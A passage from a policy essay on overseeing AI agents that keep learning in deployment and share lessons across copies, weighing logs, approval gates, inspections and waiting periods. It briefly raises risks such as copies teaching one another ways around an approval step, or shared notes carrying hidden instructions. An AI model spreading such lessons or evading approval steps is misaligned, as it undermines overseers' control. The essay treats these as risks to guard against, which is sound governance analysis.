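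American medical device law has a more detailed version of the planned-change idea. In 2022, Congress explicitly authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the manufacturer should describe the changes it plans, how it will develop, test and release them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers both updates to every device and updates for a single hospital or patient.

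This amounts to a gate that the regulator approves once and the manufacturer then operates. It suits a program that looks for tumors in scans, because the task is narrow and doctors can usually establish the right answer eventually. The developer of a general-purpose agent can't list what a million copies will learn next month, but it could commit to a testing method and specify what the copies may not learn from one another, such as customers' private details or ways around an approval step.

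AI companies' own safety frameworks also set out when they will reassess a model. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks did not name pooled learning as a trigger. Both relied mainly on increases in capability. Anthropic's also called for reassessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, which at Cursor's pace would be about 876 checkpoints. OpenAI's covered small updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. Triggers like these might catch a pooled model that had become dangerously capable, but not a false or hostile lesson that reached every copy without making any of them more capable.

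### The case against fixing rules now

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to write such triggers into law yet. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he argues that most proposals for regulating AI are designed for a company that trains a model, checks it and then deploys it. If the model changes every day, there is no distinct point between training and deployment when a regulator can inspect it. He doesn't think anyone knows what the technology will look like in a year, let alone in ten, and he fears early rules would entrench an outdated approach. If governments want safety evaluations at all, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies.

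He is right that a single inspection before release would miss most of what matters in a model that learns every day, but a quarterly inspection could miss a good deal too. An inspector who tests the current checkpoint might find harm that is still in the weights, but not harm that came and went. Suppose five of the 438 checkpoints had a fault that later updates removed. An inspector who tests 20 checkpoints at random has only about a 21% chance of picking at least one of the five. With a log, the inspector could go straight to the checkpoints that followed an unusual batch of sessions or a sudden change in test scores.

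Periodic inspection therefore works much better if the company has kept records. A duty to keep records is also less likely to become outdated than a duty to run a particular test, because a company can record what changed, who approved it and who received it for written notes, retrained weights and perhaps methods not yet invented.

Wilf-Townsend shares Patel's doubts about rules that treat a model as a finished product. The AI Act and California's SB 53, for example, apply some of their rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That amount is a rough guide to what a model can do at release, and it becomes less reliable as the model learns. He also worries about who pays when something goes wrong. In his example, a developer makes sure its model doesn't discriminate by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent who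 uses it over time unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the problem but may have been much less able than the developer to understand and guard against it, while the developer had lost some control over the model.

Pooling changes who has control in this example. If the lesson stays in the agent's own copy, some control has passed to a person who may not know how to use it. If the developer instead collects the lesson and sends it to every insurer, it regains control, because it chose to collect, test and release the update. That makes the developer a more reasonable target for liability than in Wilf-Townsend's original case. But the cause of any harm may be harder to establish, since hundreds of agents may each have contributed a little to the update.

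Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed AI regulations, with responsibility divided according to fault. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this argument with approval. Under a rule like that, courts would often decide who was at fault from a log. It could show that a developer had tested an update properly, or that it had released the update after a failed test. Companies might therefore prefer to keep vague logs, which is a good argument for legally requiring detailed ones.

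Delay is the main commercial objection to gates. If a model learns through deployment, a company that holds back an update also loses the experience the updated model would have gained. A one-hour automatic test lengthens a five-hour update cycle to six hours. A day of human review lengthens it to 29 hours, so the company would release about a sixth as many updates unless it worked on several at once. Competition is a serious argument against requiring a person to approve every checkpoint, but a weak one against automatic tests or logs. If a law required human review, the companies it covered would not lose ground to each other, but they would all lose ground to any developer it did not cover.

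### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a gate on AI development. He suggests five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. He opposes a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable.

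The speed limit includes a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research inside the company. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add this wait to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and the 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

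This gate is aimed at recursive self-improvement and would do little about pooled learning. A company could complete the full waiting period and still send its customers' copies a new checkpoint every five hours.

The two mechanisms overlap awkwardly because a waiting period needs a clear point at which a new model exists, and a model that improves by small updates may never have one. In 90 days it could go through 432 checkpoints, none much stronger than the one before, and end up much more capable than it began. If the law counted only large jumps between versions, a company could use the improving model for AI research throughout. Measuring each model against the last one that had completed the wait would prevent this, much as a drift limit measures each checkpoint against a fixed one.

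Amodei's proposal for evaluators with employee-like access would be more useful for pooled learning than occasional inspections. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Someone who is on site every week can read the update log as it grows and ask why a checkpoint was released after a poor test result. An inspector who visits once a quarter would find that hard.

### Which updates need a gate

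Every update that reaches other copies should have a log entry, because the cost is small and no correction works well without one. Whether it also needs a gate depends on what the gate would prevent and what the delay would cost. Using h and m as before, a gate is worth having if

h(1 − m)H > (1 − h)bd

Here H is the total harm that a bad update does before somebody reverses it, b is the benefit that a good update brings per day, and d is the gate's delay in days. (This leaves out the cost of running the gate and of the good updates it wrongly rejects, which would make gates somewhat less attractive.)

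Suppose notes like the one about dropped connections save the copies a combined 100 hours a day when true and waste 800 hours in total when false, and one in twenty is false. A reviewer who takes a day and catches 90% of the false notes prevents an average of 36 wasted hours per note, but the delay loses 95 hours of savings. Logging alone is therefore better for such notes. An automatic test that takes an hour loses only about four hours per note, but it would have to catch more than a tenth of these plausible mistakes to be worth running.

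Now suppose the lesson is a skill for clearing out old records, and that a bad version would do 50,000 hours of harm because nobody can restore what it deletes. The same reviewer would prevent 2,250 hours of harm on average and add the same 95 hours of delay. A log can't reduce that harm much, since it helps only with mistakes that somebody can still correct.

Leaking private information, like deleting records, can't be undone. The shipping company's own copies can share a note without any check, but once a rival's copy has read the company's plans, correcting the note won't help. Notes should therefore be checked for private details before they leave a company, even if nobody checks whether they are true.

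| Update | Log | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual note shared within one customer | Yes | None |
| Factual note shared between customers | Yes | Automatic check for private details and hidden instructions |
| Skill or note that leads copies to delete, pay, send data or change permissions | Yes | Tests and a person's approval |
| Note about what copies should want or whom they should obey | Yes | A person's approval |
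| Retrained or merged weights | Yes, with earlier checkpoints kept | Automatic tests for each checkpoint, and full tests whenever the model reaches its drift limit |

Deployers should gate every weight update because a developer can't remove one bad lesson from the weights without losing or repeating the training that followed. They should also release large updates in stages.

The numbers in these examples are invented, and developers have published very little about how often pooled lessons are harmful or how long they last. A company that logged its updates for a year could estimate both from its own records. It could then drop the gates that had caught nothing and add new ones where bad lessons had gotten through.
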